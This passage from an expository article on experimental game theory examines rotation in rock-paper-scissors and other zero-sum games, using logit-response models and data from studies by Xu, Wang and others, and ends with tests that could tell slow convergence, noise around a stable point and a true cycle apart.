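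They explain the rotation with a form of iterated logit response. Each player independently draws an action by logit choice against the group's frequencies in the previous round. Near the centre, the expected deviation from an even split is the old deviation turned by 90 degrees and shrunk to β/√3 of its length. The six random draws add a new deviation in a random direction. When β is small the new deviation dominates, and the average turn from one round to the next is β/√3 of a quarter-turn. The rotation is therefore

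β/(4√3) cycles per round

which is 0.029 at β = 0.20, the value that Xu and colleagues estimate.

This value implies that the groups had no regular cycle. A deviation from the centre shrinks to 12% of its size in one round, and the noise-free rule is stable near the centre up to β = √3 (about 1.73). The group's state moves almost at random, with an average drift of 10 degrees per round in one direction. In the fitted model, the rotation therefore comes from noise around a stable point, and the figure of one turn every 34 rounds is only an average.

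The estimate is also much lower than the one from average play. A point was worth 0.15 yuan, so β was about 1.3 per yuan, or 12 per euro at roughly nine yuan to the euro. The precision of 1.1 per point in the two-by-two games is equivalent to 69 per euro.

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, used the same design with 360 students in 60 groups and varied *a*, the payoff for a win. The game is constant-sum only when *a* = 2.

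| Payoff for a win, a | Groups analysed | Cycles per round, mean ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.031 ± 0.006 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.027 ± 0.008 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.031 ± 0.008 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.022 ± 0.008 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.018 ± 0.007 |

The result for a = 2 appears to come from the same 72 students as the 2013 experiment, so it is probably not a replication. The twelve group values in the two papers match in order, each to within 0.02.

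The group values at a = 2 have a standard deviation of 0.029. If every group had the same small β, chance alone would give a standard deviation of only about 0.017, because 299 nearly random turns average out. So groups seem to differ in how strongly their members respond, as in the two-by-two games.

Rotation was no faster at higher stakes. In the logit calculation with a fixed β per point, rotation is proportional to a while the rotation is small, so it should have doubled between a = 2 and a = 4. The expected increase is smaller if a point was worth less money in the groups with higher a.

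The logit model assumes that players know the whole group's frequencies, which these students never saw. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer a model in which players respond only to their own last result. Winners tended to repeat their action. When a was 2 or more, losers tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent's. Both habits amount to a noisy best response to the opponent's last action, so they resemble logit choice with a memory of one round.

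The model predicts 0.026 cycles per round at a = 2, compared with 0.027 in the data. Its inputs are response frequencies measured in the same 300 rounds, so the agreement shows that these frequencies are enough to produce the rotation but does not test the model on new data. A version in which players respond only to their own last action predicts almost no rotation.

Wang and colleagues also discuss a 2014 experiment by Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, which used similar games that were not zero-sum. Groups cycled persistently when players could change their action at any moment and saw the whole group's choices on a coloured map. They showed little or no sign of cycling when everyone moved at once in separate rounds.

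### Rotation in other games

*Human Social Cycling Spectrum* (2020) reports cycles in Barry O'Neill's zero-sum game, which has four actions per player. It combines three experiments from 1987 to 2013 with 358 subjects, who played between 105 and 150 rounds. Most played a fixed opponent, but one experiment matched players at random.

*Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (2012) found persistent cycles in Selten and Chmura's twelve games, at speeds that differ from game to game. At β = 1.1, the logit dynamic rotates around its rest point at 1.1 radians per unit of time in game 1 and 2.9 in game 6, so logit learning predicts that the same people's play will cycle about two and a half times as fast in game 6.

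The largest game in this group has eight actions per player. In *Pulse in collapse*, Wang and Wang (2023) generalised a three-card poker game introduced by Ken Binmore and wrote it as an exactly zero-sum matrix game, in which a strategy specifies what to do with each card. They ran three versions with different payoffs, each with twelve fixed pairs of students who played 1,000 rounds. The students did not know the payoff matrix, but they saw their own payoff and their opponent's strategy. Their pay depended on their rank among students in the same role, so their incentives were not quite the same as the game's payoffs.

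Wang and Wang compared play with simulated logit dynamics at a precision of 50. They chose this value to bring the simulation close to minimax play, so it is not an estimate from human data. They report that the simulation was closer than minimax to the students' play in all three versions. The frequencies they list for the last 200 rounds bear this out in only two:

| Version | Distance from minimax | Distance from logit simulation |
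|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.16 |

In versions B and C the column player has more than one minimax strategy, and the distances use the one that Wang and Wang's solver returned.

The evidence on movement is strongest in version A, where only two strategies per player survive the repeated removal of inferior ones. Wang and Wang measured rotation in each of the 120 pairs of the sixteen strategies. The same four rotations were strongest in the human data and the simulation, ran in the same directions, and involved only the surviving strategies. The match was worse in version C, where the simulation's strongest rotation was weak in human play and another of its main rotations ran in the opposite direction.

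Early in version A, students also favoured row 8, which nobody should play in the long run. In rounds 11 to 20 they chose it 17 to 19 times more often than each surviving row, out of 120 choices. Row 8 earns the most against an opponent who picks at random, but loses this advantage as the opponent learns. The simulation and the replicator dynamic both show the same early surge, so it does not distinguish logit learning from exponential weights.

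### Slow convergence, noise or a true cycle

A small, steady rotation could come from a spiral that has not yet reached its rest point, from noise that keeps pushing play off a stable rest point, or from a cycle that would persist without noise. Xu and colleagues argue against slow convergence because the rotation did not fade. The average group made 1.1 net turns in the first 100 rounds and 4.3 in the last 100. But a spiral can get closer to its rest point without turning more slowly, so counting turns cannot rule out slow convergence.

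Distance from the even mix is hard to measure in a group of six. Even if every player mixed evenly, the share choosing rock would typically differ from one third by 19 percentage points, so a smaller spiral or cycle would be invisible in any one round. With 60 players the typical difference would be 6 points, so larger groups would help separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Swings over time | Swings in larger groups | Where play spends its time |
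|---|---|---|---|
| Slow convergence | Shrink | Still shrink over time | Ever closer to the centre |
| Noise around a stable point | Stay the same size | Smaller, in proportion to 1/√N | Mostly near the centre |
| True cycle | Stay the same size | Stay the same size | In a ring around the centre |

Round-by-round records of the existing experiments would be enough for another test. If play really went round once every 34 rounds, the share choosing rock would tend to be high again 34 rounds after a peak and low after 17. Under the model that Xu and colleagues fitted, a peak is almost no help in predicting play even two rounds later.

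Experiments that change the game partway through are better suited to detecting slow convergence. *Evolutionary Rotation in Switching Incentive Zero-Sum Games* (2012) uses data from one such experiment, in which thirteen groups of twelve University of Michigan students played seven exactly zero-sum two-by-two games over 825 rounds, with random matching. Each change of game leaves play away from the new equilibrium. If play then spirals toward that equilibrium, its swings should start wide and shrink after each change, while noise would produce swings of about the same size throughout.

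Raising the stakes could distinguish noisy rotation from a true cycle. If β = 0.20 per point is right and stays fixed as pay rises, paying about nine times as much per point would take rock-paper-scissors players past the stability threshold, and the noisy rotation should become a cycle with a visible ring. But stakes have had only a weak effect in experiments so far, which suggests that people would not respond that strongly. The prediction about games 1 and 6 can be tested without a new experiment, using Selten and Chmura's public data.
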